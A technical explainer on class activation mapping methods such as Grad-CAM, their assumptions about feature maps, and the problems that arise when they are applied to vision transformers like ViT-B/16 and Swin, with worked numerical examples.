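# Class activation mapping methods and their assumptions on convolutional networks and vision transformers

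## Class activation maps, feature maps and image tokens

Class activation mapping (CAM) is a family of methods for explaining the output of an image classifier. Given an image and a class, such as "dog", a CAM method produces a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the regions where the evidence for "dog" came from. Researchers designed these methods for convolutional neural networks, the dominant image classifiers of the 2010s, but now also use them on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM, the best-known CAM method, or a close relative of it to vision transformers. Most of those papers did not fully describe how they had adapted the method. The adaptation takes some thought because a CAM heatmap displays numbers from inside the network, which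 the two kinds of network arrange differently.

### Feature maps and the original CAM

A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output, and each filter responds to a local pattern, from simple patterns such as edges in early layers to more specific ones in later layers. Each layer produces a *feature map*, an array of values with a height, a width and a number of channels. A *channel* is a two-dimensional slice of that array containing one filter's responses at every position. Most convolutional networks also apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero.

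A standard example is ResNet-50, from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) by He, Zhang and colleagues. For a 224×224-pixel image, its last feature map has 7×7 positions and 2,048 channels, so one step on the grid corresponds to 32 pixels in the image. *Global average pooling* (GAP) then replaces each channel with its mean over the 49 positions. A linear layer turns the 2,048 means into 1,000 scores, one for each class in the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The softmax function turns these scores, called *logits*, into probabilities.

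The original CAM rests on a small piece of algebra about this ending. Write Aₖ(i, j) for the value of channel k at position (i, j), Z for the number of positions, and wₖ for the weight that the linear layer gives channel k for the chosen class. Leaving aside the layer's constant term, which is the same for every image, the logit is

S = Σₖ wₖ · mean(Aₖ) = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j).

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so

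S = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j), where M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j).

M has one value for each position, and the mean of those values is exactly the logit. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, named M the class activation map. They enlarged it to the size of the image and drew it on top. (They wrote the pooling as a sum instead of a mean, which changes the scale by the factor Z and nothing else.)

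For example, suppose a grid has four positions and two channels. Channel 1 holds 4, 2, 0, 2 and channel 2 holds 0, 2, 6, 0, so each has a mean of 2. If the weights are 3 and −1, the logit is 3·2 − 1·2 = 4. Applying the same weights at each position gives the map 12, 4, −6, 6, whose mean is also 4. The first position contributed most to the logit, and the third reduced it.

The algebra holds whatever the channels encode, but reading the map as evidence requires a further assumption. Zhou and colleagues offered the intuition that each channel responds to some visual pattern, so its values show where that pattern is present. They supported this with a localisation test, in which they drew a box around the largest region where the map exceeded 20% of its maximum and compared the box with the object's true position. Their best network, trained only on class labels, had a top-5 error of 37.1%,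 compared with 34.2% for AlexNet, an older network trained with the true boxes.

Many networks of the time ended in several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, and the derivation fails for these networks. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with GAP and a single linear layer, then retrained the networks. Most lost only one or two percentage points of accuracy, but AlexNet's top-1 error rose from 42.6% to 51.1% before they added convolutional layers to compensate.

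### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for surgery. They took the channel weights from gradients instead of from the final layer. The gradient of the logit with respect to a value in the feature map is the rate at which the logit changes when that value changes slightly, and standard software computes it for any differentiable network. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions of a channel and uses the result as the channel's weight:

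αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ ).

A single number, αₖ, represents everything the network does with channel k after the *tapped layer* (the layer whose output the method uses). Selvaraju and colleagues call this a partial linearisation of the rest of the network.

On a network that ends in GAP and one linear layer, the gradient is wₖ/Z at every position. Selvaraju and colleagues treat αₖ and wₖ as equal. If pooling takes the mean, they differ by a constant factor of 1/Z, which has no effect once the map is scaled to a fixed colour range. In the example above, the Grad-CAM weights are 3/4 and −1/4, and the weighted sum is 3, 1, −1.5, 1.5, which is the earlier map divided by four.

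The other novelty is the ReLU, which sets negative values in the map to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to keep only features that raise the class score, and argued that positions with negative values probably belong to other classes in the picture. Their maps localised objects less well without the ReLU. But removing negative values changes the map's mean, so it no longer equals the logit. In the example, replacing −6 with zero raises the mean from 4, which is the logit, to 5.5, which doesn't correspond to anything the network computed.

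Because it uses gradients, Grad-CAM can be applied to VGG-16, a network with fully connected layers, without the rebuilding that CAM requires. Grad-CAM had a top-1 localisation error of 56.51% on the unmodified network, against 57.20% for CAM on the rebuilt one. CAM had the lower top-5 localisation error, 45.14% against 46.41%. The two methods were therefore about equally good at locating objects, but the rebuilt network misclassified 33.40% of the images, compared with 30.38% for the unmodified one.

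### The common recipe and its variants

Most later methods kept the outline. In their review of the field, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, write the common form as h(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ), where h is usually a ReLU, and observe that most CAM papers differ in how they estimate the weights, where they take the feature map, and how they evaluate the result. In practice a user

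1. taps a layer and stores its feature map;
2. computes a weight for each channel;
3. adds up the weighted channels;
4. rectifies the sum;
5. enlarges it to the size of the image;
6. normalises it, usually to the range from 0 to 1, and colours it.

The last two steps, interpolation and normalisation, affect what a viewer sees. A 7×7 map has 49 values, while the overlay has 50,176 pixels, so the smooth outlines in a published heatmap come from interpolation between grid points. Normalising discards the absolute size of the values, so a map of very weak evidence can look as bright as a map of strong evidence.

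Five of the variants fit this recipe, with changes mainly at the weighting step, and FullGrad departs from it:

- Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average of the gradients by a weighted one, with the aim of covering more of the object.
- XGrad-CAM weights the gradient at each position by that position's share of the channel's total activation.
- LayerCAM gives every position in every channel its own weight, the positive part of the gradient there.
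- Score-CAM uses no gradients: it turns each channel into a mask over the image and takes the class score of the masked image as the channel's weight.
- Ablation-CAM sets one channel at a time to zero and derives its weight from the fall in the class score.
- FullGrad taps no single layer; it adds up gradient terms from the input and from the biases, the constant terms, of layers throughout the network.

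### How a vision transformer processes an image

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The transformer uses attention, which passes information between the elements of a sequence, and no convolution. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. The resulting vision transformer (ViT) comes in several sizes. ViT-B/16 is the base size with patches of 16×16 pixels.

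ViT-B/16 cuts a 224×224-pixel image into 14×14 = 196 patches. Each patch contains 16·16·3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 768 numbers, the *patch token*. The two numbers are equal by coincidence, since the larger ViT-L/16 turns the same 768 colour values into 1,024 numbers. A *channel* in a transformer is one coordinate of these vectors, taken across all the patches.

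The model then adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector specific to that place in the sequence. Without it, the network would have no information about where a patch came from. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues removed the position embeddings, accuracy on one ImageNet test fell from about 64% to 61%. Embeddings that encoded a patch's row and column did no better than those that encoded only its place in the sequence. The model learned the grid layout without being given it, in that neighbouring patches ended up with similar position embeddings.

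The sequence also includes one extra vector, the *class token* (CLS). It doesn't correspond to any patch and starts with the same value for every image, so any information it gains about a particular image must come from the patch tokens. The full input has 197 tokens with 768 channels each.

Twelve blocks of identical design follow. If z is the array of tokens that enters a block, the block computes

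z′ = z + MSA(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′)),

where MSA is multi-head self-attention, MLP a small two-layer network, and LN LayerNorm.

*Self-attention* is the only place where tokens exchange information. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token using three learned linear maps. It takes the dot product of one token's query with the keys of all 197 tokens, divides by the square root of the key length, and applies softmax, which yields 197 positive weights that sum to one. The token's output is the weighted average of all the values. With only three tokens and scaled products of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. ViT-B/16 does this in twelve parallel *heads* with vectors of length 64, joins the twelve results, and applies another linear map. The token for a patch in one corner can use information from the opposite corner in the first block, whereas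 a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood.

The additions in the two formulas are *residual connections*. Attention and the MLP each add an update to a token rather than replacing it, so a token that leaves the last block is its starting vector plus 24 updates. ResNet-50 also uses residual connections and is named after them.

*Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) introduced LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a set of values, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned gain and bias to each channel. In a ViT, the set is the 768 channels of one token. If a token had four channels holding 1, 3, 5 and 7, the mean would be 4 and the standard deviation about 2.24, so the normalised values would be −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 before gain and bias. A token holding 10, 30, 50 and 70 would give the same four numbers. Each channel's output therefore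 depends on all the others in the token, and two of the four normalised values are negative although every input was positive.

The MLP processes each token separately. Its first linear layer expands the token's 768 channels to 3,072, and its second reduces them to 768 again. The *GELU* comes between the two layers. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines it as x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. It resembles a smoothed ReLU. An input of 1 gives 0.84 and an input of −3 gives nearly zero, but an input of −1 gives −0.16, where a ReLU would give zero. Tokens contain negative values mainly because a linear layer and a residual addition follow the GELU, and either can produce any sign. In ResNet-50, a ReLU follows the addition, so every value in the last feature map is zero or positive.

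After the twelfth block, ViT-B/16 applies LayerNorm to the class token and passes it to the classifier, which is a single linear layer in the fine-tuned model. The classifier does not use the final patch tokens. Other ViTs average the patch tokens instead and don't need a class token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues first found that averaging performed very poorly, but they traced the problem to the learning rate. With a suitable learning rate, both designs worked about equally well. Two models called "ViT" can therefore differ in the part of the network that the CAM derivation depends on.

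### Swin, a transformer with a shrinking grid

*Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin et al., 2021) brought back several features of convolutional networks. Swin starts from patches of only 4×4 pixels, giving a grid of 56×56 = 3,136 tokens. Attention among all of them would need almost ten million weights per head. Swin instead computes attention within windows of 7×7 tokens, so each token attends to 49. Every other block shifts the windows by three positions so that information can cross their borders. Between stages, a layer merges each 2×2 group of neighbouring tokens into one and doubles the number of channels. The grid shrinks from 56×56 to 28×28, 14×14 and finally 7×7, where a single window covers the whole image. The smallest version, Swin-T, ends with 768 channels and the larger Swin-B with 1,024.

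Swin has no class token. It averages the last feature map over its 49 positions and applies a linear layer, as ResNet-50 does, and Liu and colleagues found this as accurate as using a class token. The original CAM algebra therefore holds for Swin without changing the model, provided A is the array that enters the pooling. But Swin's blocks contain LayerNorm, GELU and residual additions, so the channels can have negative values.

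| | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final grid for a 224×224 image | 7×7 | 7×7 | 14×14, plus a class token |
| Channels | 2,048 | 768 | 768 |
| Sign of the values | zero or positive | either | either |
| Input to the classifier | mean over the grid | mean over the grid | class token |

ViT-B/16 can also supply an array of the right shape. Dropping the class token and arranging the 196 patch tokens in a 14 × 14 grid gives an array with 768 channels, which any CAM program will accept. Wall and colleagues point out that this rearrangement is for visualisation and does not imply that the network itself represents space as a grid. They also list other arrays inside a transformer block that could replace A, including the attention weights, normalised tokens and MLP output. Each gives the heatmap a different mathematical meaning.

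## What the methods assume about a feature map

A CAM program checks only that an array has a height, a width and channels. For the heatmap to explain the classification, the array and the layers after it must meet four more conditions. Convolutional networks meet them at least roughly, but each condition may not hold in a transformer because of some part of its architecture.

### The four assumptions

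The *bottleneck assumption* is that all evidence for the class passes through the tapped layer's feature map, A. The logit is then S = g(A), so nothing else about the image can change it once A is fixed. ResNet-50 satisfies this at its last layer because the pooling and the linear layer have no other input. Its residual connections don't violate the assumption if the user taps a block's output, after the addition, but a tap on the convolutional branch inside the block misses whatever the shortcut carries. In a ViT, the class token bypasses the patch grid. By the middle of the network it already contains information from the patches, so the logit is S = g(A, c), where c is the class token's vector, and a heatmap built from patch tokens leaves out the evidence already in c. After the last block the classifier uses only c, so the gradient with respect to the patch tokens is zero. Swin pools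 its final grid and has no such bypass.

Enlarging a small map and laying it over the photograph relies on the *location assumption*, that the value at a grid position describes the image region at that position. Zhou and colleagues expected each unit's pattern to lie inside its receptive field, the part of the image that can affect that unit. Local filters make this true layer by layer. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) point out in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that output i of a filter of width 2k+1 depends only on inputs i−k to i+k, and that padding keeps successive layers aligned. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because it has the most class-specific features of any layer that keeps a spatial layout, which fully connected layers lose. However, receptive fields grow with depth, so a value in a deep convolutional layer can depend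 on much more of the image than the small square that the overlay colours. Self-attention removes the receptive-field limit, so a value can depend on any part of the image.

The *presence assumption* is that channel values are non-negative, with a high value meaning that a pattern is present and zero meaning that it is absent. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) motivates its method with an idealised case in which A is 1 where the network detects a pattern and 0 elsewhere. A ReLU guarantees non-negative values, and Selvaraju and colleagues computed Grad-CAM from rectified feature maps. But no layer guarantees that a channel stands for one recognisable pattern, which Wall and colleagues count among Grad-CAM's premises. They say that transformer tokens lack the same interpretability.

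In a transformer, residual additions and LayerNorm leave channels with values of both signs, so zero no longer means that a feature is absent. A channel with a negative weight can therefore raise the class score at some positions, whereas with rectified values it could only lower it. For example, if a channel has a weight of −1 and holds −3, 0 and 2 at three positions, it contributes 3, 0 and −2. The position with the most negative value supplies the most evidence for the class, and a method that discards channels with negative weights loses that evidence.

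The *linearity assumption* is that the logit depends almost linearly on the feature map, so gradients or single weights can account for it. It requires the gradient to stay about the same as a value shrinks from its actual size to zero. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss a standard counterexample, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 the output is 1 and the gradient is zero, but reducing x to zero reduces the output to zero. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) makes a similar objection to Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM, arguing that gradients underestimate how sensitive the output is to the features. Methods with one weight per channel also require the gradient to be the same at every position.

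Global average pooling followed by a linear layer meets both requirements exactly. A transformer usually has several nonlinear steps between the tapped layer and the logit: the softmax in attention, the division in LayerNorm, and the GELU. Even the output of ViT-B/16's last block passes through one LayerNorm before the logit.

### How far each method depends on them

The variants differ most on linearity. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) and *Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) avoid gradients, which are valid only near the actual activation values, but still give each channel a single weight. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) designed *LayerCAM* to produce usable maps from earlier layers as well as the last one. It weights each position separately, so the gradient doesn't need to be uniform across positions.

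FullGrad (Srinivas and Fleuret) is the only one of the six methods that doesn't need a bottleneck, because it collects terms from the whole network. These terms sum exactly to the output in ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, but other activation functions need extra correction terms. The map omits the biases of fully connected layers because they have no position in the image.

| Method | Bottleneck | Location | Presence | Linearity |
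|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | needed | needed | needed: ignores negative gradients | needed: local gradient, one weight per channel |
| XGrad-CAM | needed | needed | needed: divides by the channel's total activation | needed: local gradient, one weight per channel |
| LayerCAM | needed at each tapped layer | needed | needed: ignores negative gradients | partly: local gradient, but a weight for each position |
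| Score-CAM | needed | needed for both the masks and the final map | needed: high values keep pixels visible | partly: no gradient, but one weight per channel |
| Ablation-CAM | needed | needed | needed: setting a channel to zero must mean removing its pattern | partly: no gradient, but one weight per channel |
| FullGrad | not needed | needed at every layer | not needed: uses absolute values | partly: exact for piecewise linear networks |

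### The weights for an exactly linear head

A network that ends in pooling and one linear layer shows what the methods have in common. Its logit is again S = Σₖ wₖ · mean(Aₖ), and every gradient in channel k is wₖ/Z. Five of the methods, including Grad-CAM, have simple weights for this network.

- Grad-CAM's weight is wₖ/Z, the same as CAM's up to scale.
- XGrad-CAM gives the same result. The code by Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) multiplies gradients by activations, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the activations. A constant gradient comes out of the sum, and the activations cancel.
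- LayerCAM uses ReLU(wₖ)/Z at every position, so it keeps only channels with positive wₖ.
- Grad-CAM++ multiplies each positive gradient by a coefficient, then adds up the results. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, simplify the coefficient to 1/(2 + g·ΣAₖ), where g is the gradient at that position and ΣAₖ is the channel's total. Substituting g = wₖ/Z turns it into 1/(2 + wₖ·mean(Aₖ)), and the sum over Z positions is ReLU(wₖ)/(2 + wₖ·mean(Aₖ)).
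- Ablation-CAM takes the fall in the logit when a channel becomes zero, divided by the original logit. The fall is wₖ·mean(Aₖ), so the weight is wₖ·mean(Aₖ)/S.

Score-CAM has no such formula, because its weights depend on how the entire network responds to masked images. FullGrad also depends on the layers before the head.

Numbers make the differences easier to see. Take the earlier example, with channels 4, 2, 0, 2 and 0, 2, 6, 0 and weights 3 and −1, and add a third channel, 0, 0, 0, 4, with a weight of 2. The channel means are 2, 2 and 1, so the logit is 6 − 2 + 2 = 6. The CAM map is 12, 4, −6, 14, which also has a mean of 6. After negative values become zero and each map is divided by its maximum, the results are:

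| Method | Channel weights | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 3, −1, 2 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM | 0.75, −0.25, 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | 0.75, 0, 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.375, 0, 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1, −0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.83 |

LayerCAM makes position 2 brighter because it drops the channel that counted against the class there. Ablation-CAM moves the peak from position 4 to position 1 because its weight includes the channel's mean, which favours channels that are active over a large area. Grad-CAM++ gives such channels less weight, since a large wₖ·mean(Aₖ) increases the denominator. This effect may be slight in practice, as Lerma and Lucas found that in VGG-16 the term added to 2 in the denominator is usually small, which leaves a weight close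 to half the sum of the positive gradients. For a linear head, this weight produces the LayerCAM map up to scale.

For this kind of head, CAM already accounts exactly for the logit before rectification, so the departures in the last three rows can't be correcting an error in CAM. They measure somewhat different quantities, such as how much of the score would be lost if a whole channel were removed.

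The sign of the values also matters in the Grad-CAM++ formula. Its denominator is never below 2 when the feature map is rectified and wₖ is positive. Swin has the same kind of head, but its channels can take negative values, so a weight of 4 and a channel mean of −0.5 would make the denominator zero.

### A convolutional network that breaks the assumptions

VGG-16 has fully connected layers rather than a pooled linear head. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) tests CAM-based methods on such networks by disconnecting part of the image from the classifier. A heatmap that marks the disconnected part must be wrong, so the test needs no human judgement about what a good explanation looks like.

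They began with a mathematical result for a small network made up of one convolutional layer with V filters, a ReLU, max pooling and a linear layer. They set to zero all the linear weights attached to the lower half of the pooled map. The filters and the remaining weights were random, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, as in a network before training. If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score at position (i, j) satisfies

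E[L(i, j)] ≥ ((V − 20)/√V) · √(h′w′/(16π)) · (τ²/(hw)) · ‖m‖.

Here h × w is the size of the feature map, h′ × w′ its size after pooling, and ‖m‖ the Euclidean norm of the image patch under the filter. The bound is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, including in the lower half, which has almost no effect on the logit. This is because each channel's Grad-CAM weight is a random number centred on zero, so the weighted sum at a position is as likely to be negative as positive. The final ReLU sets negative sums to zero, which makes the average positive. In any one random network, a given position in the lower half therefore has about an even chance of being blank. The theorem doesn't imply that Grad-CAM always marks the disconnected region, and it covers only untrained networks with a single linear layer.

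To test whether the effect survives training, Taimeskhanov and colleagues built a variant of VGG-16. They removed the last pooling step, which left a 14×14 feature map with 256 channels in front of the first fully connected layer. They fixed at zero every weight in that layer attached to the bottom nine of the map's 14 rows, then trained the network on ImageNet. As a result, the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, could not influence the output. The network reached 66.5% top-1 accuracy, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the zeroed weights. Taimeskhanov and colleagues say the loss is small because ImageNet photographs tend to have their subject in the centre.

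They then made two sets of 100 images, each with one image per animal class. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class. The visible seam makes these images unrealistic, so for STACK-GEN they had an image generator draw one animal on top of another of the same kind, and cropped the pictures so that one animal lay mostly in the disconnected zone. In both sets, that zone contains features typical of the predicted class that can't have contributed to the prediction.

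The score for each heatmap is the Euclidean norm of its bottom 54 rows divided by the norm of the whole map, here multiplied by 100. The correct score is zero. A heatmap with the same value everywhere would score √(54/224) × 100, or about 49.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
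| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

(Opti-CAM searches for the channel weights that maximise the score of the masked image. Eigen-CAM extracts the dominant pattern in the feature map without using the class at all.)

Every method except HiResCAM produced some heat in the disconnected zone, though the amounts were moderate for the methods closest to Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's score of 22.7 corresponds to only about 5% of the map's squared intensity, because the score is a ratio of norms. Differences of a point or two between methods mean little, since the standard deviation across images was 8 to 13 points for Grad-CAM and the four variants tested here.

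### Why a large dense layer causes the error

A fully connected, or dense, layer has a separate weight for every position in every channel. In the altered VGG-16, the first such layer connects 256 × 14 × 14 = 50,176 inputs to 4,096 outputs, which takes about 206 million weights. The network can therefore use the same channel differently at the top and bottom of the image, or ignore it in one of those places. A CAM method that gives each channel a single number can't represent this difference.

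A grid with one channel and two positions shows the error. Let the channel hold 2 at the top and 5 at the bottom, and let the dense layer's weights be 4 and 0. The logit is 4·2 + 0·5 = 8, all of it from the top. Grad-CAM averages the gradients 4 and 0 to get 2, so its map is 4 at the top and 10 at the bottom, and the position that contributed nothing is the brightest. The logit here is exactly linear in the feature map, so the error comes from assuming that the gradient is the same at every position.

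The same thing happens in the masked network. A channel that responds to fur gets a positive weight because of the upper animal, and the method applies that weight to the lower animal too. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM have this problem even though they don't use gradients. Score-CAM masks the image with a whole channel and Ablation-CAM deletes a whole channel, so each measures an effect that comes from the connected part and spreads it over the entire grid. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) describes Grad-CAM's error as a violation of the dummy axiom, the rule that an input with no effect on the output should get no credit. The violation can occur whenever gradients vary across positions, which is common when several layers follow the tapped one.

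HiResCAM avoids the averaging by multiplying each value by its own gradient before adding up the channels. In the two-position example this gives 8 and 0, the true contributions. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) proved that the map is exact in this sense for any convolutional network that ends in a single dense layer. They also proved that with a pooled linear head HiResCAM reduces to CAM, as Grad-CAM does. Taimeskhanov and colleagues didn't test LayerCAM or FullGrad, but both multiply by the gradient at each position, so their formulas also give zero where that gradient is zero.

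HiResCAM scored perfectly, but its maps were blank from pixel row 89 down, which is 61% of the image. Only the bottom 24% was disconnected, so the maps also left out 37% of the image that did influence the prediction. The location assumption fails here. The lowest connected row of the feature map is centred about 72 pixels from the top of the image, but its values depend on pixels down to row 170. Its receptive field reaches about 98 pixels in each direction, nearly half the height of the image. HiResCAM correctly shows which grid positions the classifier used, but the values at those positions also depend on pixels far outside the patches beneath them.

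The averaging error also occurs without such an artificially severe mask. Draelos and Carin replaced the pooling in a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 with one dense layer and retrained them on photographs of 20 kinds of object. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions for all 20, yet they overlapped the objects' outlines slightly better than HiResCAM's did. On the ResNet variant, the average overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin suggest that averaging spreads the heat beyond the places the network used, which happens to cover more of the object. A user who judges heatmaps by how well they fit the object would then prefer the less accurate one.

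This error doesn't arise when Grad-CAM is applied to the last convolutional layer of an ordinary ResNet-50, because pooling gives every position the same weight. It can occur in a ViT that classifies from its class token. In the last block, the class token takes an average over the patches, weighted by attention that differs from patch to patch. A patch with almost no attention weight has little influence on the logit at that point, but Grad-CAM still multiplies its channels by gradients averaged over the whole grid.

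## Choosing the layer and rebuilding a grid from tokens

On ResNet-50, a Grad-CAM user has little to decide because the last feature map is already a grid and everything the classifier uses passes through it. On ViT-B/16, the user has to build the grid from tokens, and the choice of layer determines how much of the classifier's evidence the heatmap can show.

### From a token sequence to a grid

At most points in ViT-B/16, the activations for one image form an array with 197 rows and 768 columns, one row for each token. Row 0 is the class token, and the other 196 rows correspond to the image patches, ordered left to right and top to bottom. To turn this array into a feature map, a program deletes row 0, reshapes the rest into a 14 × 14 grid, and moves the channels to the front, as CAM code written for convolutional networks requires. Counting from zero, the patch at row r and column c of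 the grid comes from row 1 + 14r + c of the array, so the patch at (2, 4) comes from row 33. The program rearranges the gradients in the same way.

Users of the open-source library pytorch-grad-cam supply a short function that converts the activations into a grid, according to the library's documentation, *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*.

Some mistakes in that function produce a heatmap that doesn't correspond to the image without causing an error message. If the function deletes the last row instead of the first, 196 rows remain, but the class token lands in the top left corner and every patch moves one place to the right. If it reshapes the array directly into 768×14×14 without moving the channels, the number of values is again correct, but each "channel" holds different coordinates of one or two patches.

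The number of extra tokens and the size of the grid also vary between models. DeiT, a ViT variant, has a distillation token as well as a class token, and neither belongs in the grid. MMPretrain, another toolkit, has a command option for the number of extra tokens, described in its guide *CAM Visualization*. The pytorch-gradcam tutorial *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models* uses a larger ViT that cuts a 384×384-pixel image into 32×32-pixel patches, so its grid is 12×12.

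### Which number to differentiate

The method takes the gradient of a single number that the network computes. For classification, this is usually the logit of the chosen class. The tutorial explains that a class's softmax probability also rises when the other classes' logits fall, so the gradient of a probability mixes evidence for one class with evidence against the others.

Using the gradient of the class probability instead of the logit can reverse the sign of a channel's weight. Suppose a model choosing between "cat" and "dog" gives "cat" a probability of 0.9. Increasing one channel raises the cat logit at a rate of 2 and the dog logit at a rate of 3. The gradient of the cat logit is 2, so Grad-CAM counts the channel as evidence for "cat". The gradient of the cat probability is 0.9 · 0.1 · (2 − 3) = −0.09, so with this gradient the channel counts against "cat". Normalising the map hides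 the small size of this gradient but not its sign.

Either choice can be right, depending on what the user wants to explain. Wall and colleagues describe CLIP-ES, a segmentation method that deliberately uses the probability so that the weights reflect competition between the classes. CLIP-ES is built on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The user also has to decide whether to explain the predicted class or the true one, and must identify that class by name because class numbers depend on the model. For example, "Egyptian cat" is number 285 in the tutorial's ResNet-50 and 2405 in its Swin model.

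### Why the final patch tokens have no gradient

A user who follows the habit from convolutional networks will tap the output of the last block. On ViT-B/16 this produces a blank map. Write c for the class token that enters block 12, and w for the classifier's weights for the chosen class. Leaving out the constant term, the rest of the computation is

c′ = c + attention(c, patch tokens)

c″ = c′ + MLP(LN(c′))

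S = w · LN(c″).

The patch tokens appear only in the attention term of the first line. Block 12 also computes new patch tokens, but no later step uses them, so their gradient is zero, which makes every channel weight and the whole map zero. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) ran into this problem in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* when they needed a Grad-CAM baseline for ViT-B. The gradient at the model's last output was zero for all tokens except the class token.

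These final patch tokens are also untrained, according to *GradToken* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025). Training adjusts the last block's MLP only through its effect on the class token, so training never corrects what that MLP does to the patch tokens.

The last point at which patch tokens can influence the logit is the input to block 12's attention, which is the output of the block's first LayerNorm. This is why the grad-cam documentation lists that LayerNorm, `blocks[-1].norm1` in the code, as the usual choice for a ViT. The same project's tutorial instead uses the output of the second-to-last block, one step earlier.

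The two taps differ by a single LayerNorm, which is enough to change the map. In the earlier LayerNorm example, the two tokens were (1, 3, 5, 7) and (10, 30, 50, 70). After normalisation they are identical, so Grad-CAM gives both patches the same heat. Before normalisation, the second patch gets ten times as much heat as the first, whatever the channel weights are. The tutorial also advises tapping the last layer before the pooling or the classifier. Following this advice literally in a ViT means tapping the final LayerNorm, which gives a blank map, and the tutorial's own ViT recipe departs from the advice.

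### What a map from the last block leaves out

The class token enters block 12 carrying information from the patches, added by attention in the eleven earlier blocks. A map from the first LayerNorm of block 12 covers only the patch information that attention adds to the class token in that block, so the bottleneck assumption still fails even though the gradient is non-zero.

A toy version of the last block shows what can go wrong. Give every token one channel, leave out LayerNorm and the MLP, and hold the attention weights fixed. The class token is 1 and two patch tokens are 2 and 4. The class token gives weight 0.5 to itself and 0.25 to each patch, so its new value is

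1 + 0.5·1 + 0.25·2 + 0.25·4 = 3.

If the classifier doubles this value, the logit is 6. The gradient for each patch is 2 · 0.25 = 0.5, and the Grad-CAM map is 1 for the first patch and 2 for the second. The map sums to 3, which is half the logit, and the other half came from the class token.

If the class token had started at zero and picked up its value of 1 from the first patch in an earlier block, the first patch would have supplied 1 + 3 = 4 of the logit and the second 2. The map would still show the second patch as brighter. Its values are correct for the last block, but its ranking of the patches is wrong for the network as a whole. After normalisation, a viewer also can't tell whether the map accounts for half of the logit or nearly all of it.

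Tapping an earlier block widens the coverage:

| Tapped tensor in ViT-B/16 | Attention updates of the class token still to come | Updates already made |
|---|---|---|
| Output of block 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Output of block 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Output of block 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Input to block 1 | 12 | 0 |

At the input to block 1, the class token is the same for every image, so the bottleneck assumption holds completely. But the linearity assumption is much less plausible there, because twelve blocks of softmax, LayerNorm and GELU lie between the tapped tensor and the logit. The channels are also unlikely to represent recognisable patterns, since they are only weighted sums of a patch's colours plus a position embedding. No patch grid in a ViT with a class-token head has both full coverage and a linear path to the logit, as ResNet-50's last feature map does.

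The table counts updates without measuring their size, and the last update may matter more than the others. When Chefer and colleagues restricted their own explanation method to the last block, its pixel accuracy at outlining objects fell only from 79.7% to 78.3%. Restricting it to a single block near the input lowered accuracy to 60.3%. These results give some support for using the last block, although agreement with an object's outline doesn't measure what share of the logit the map covers.

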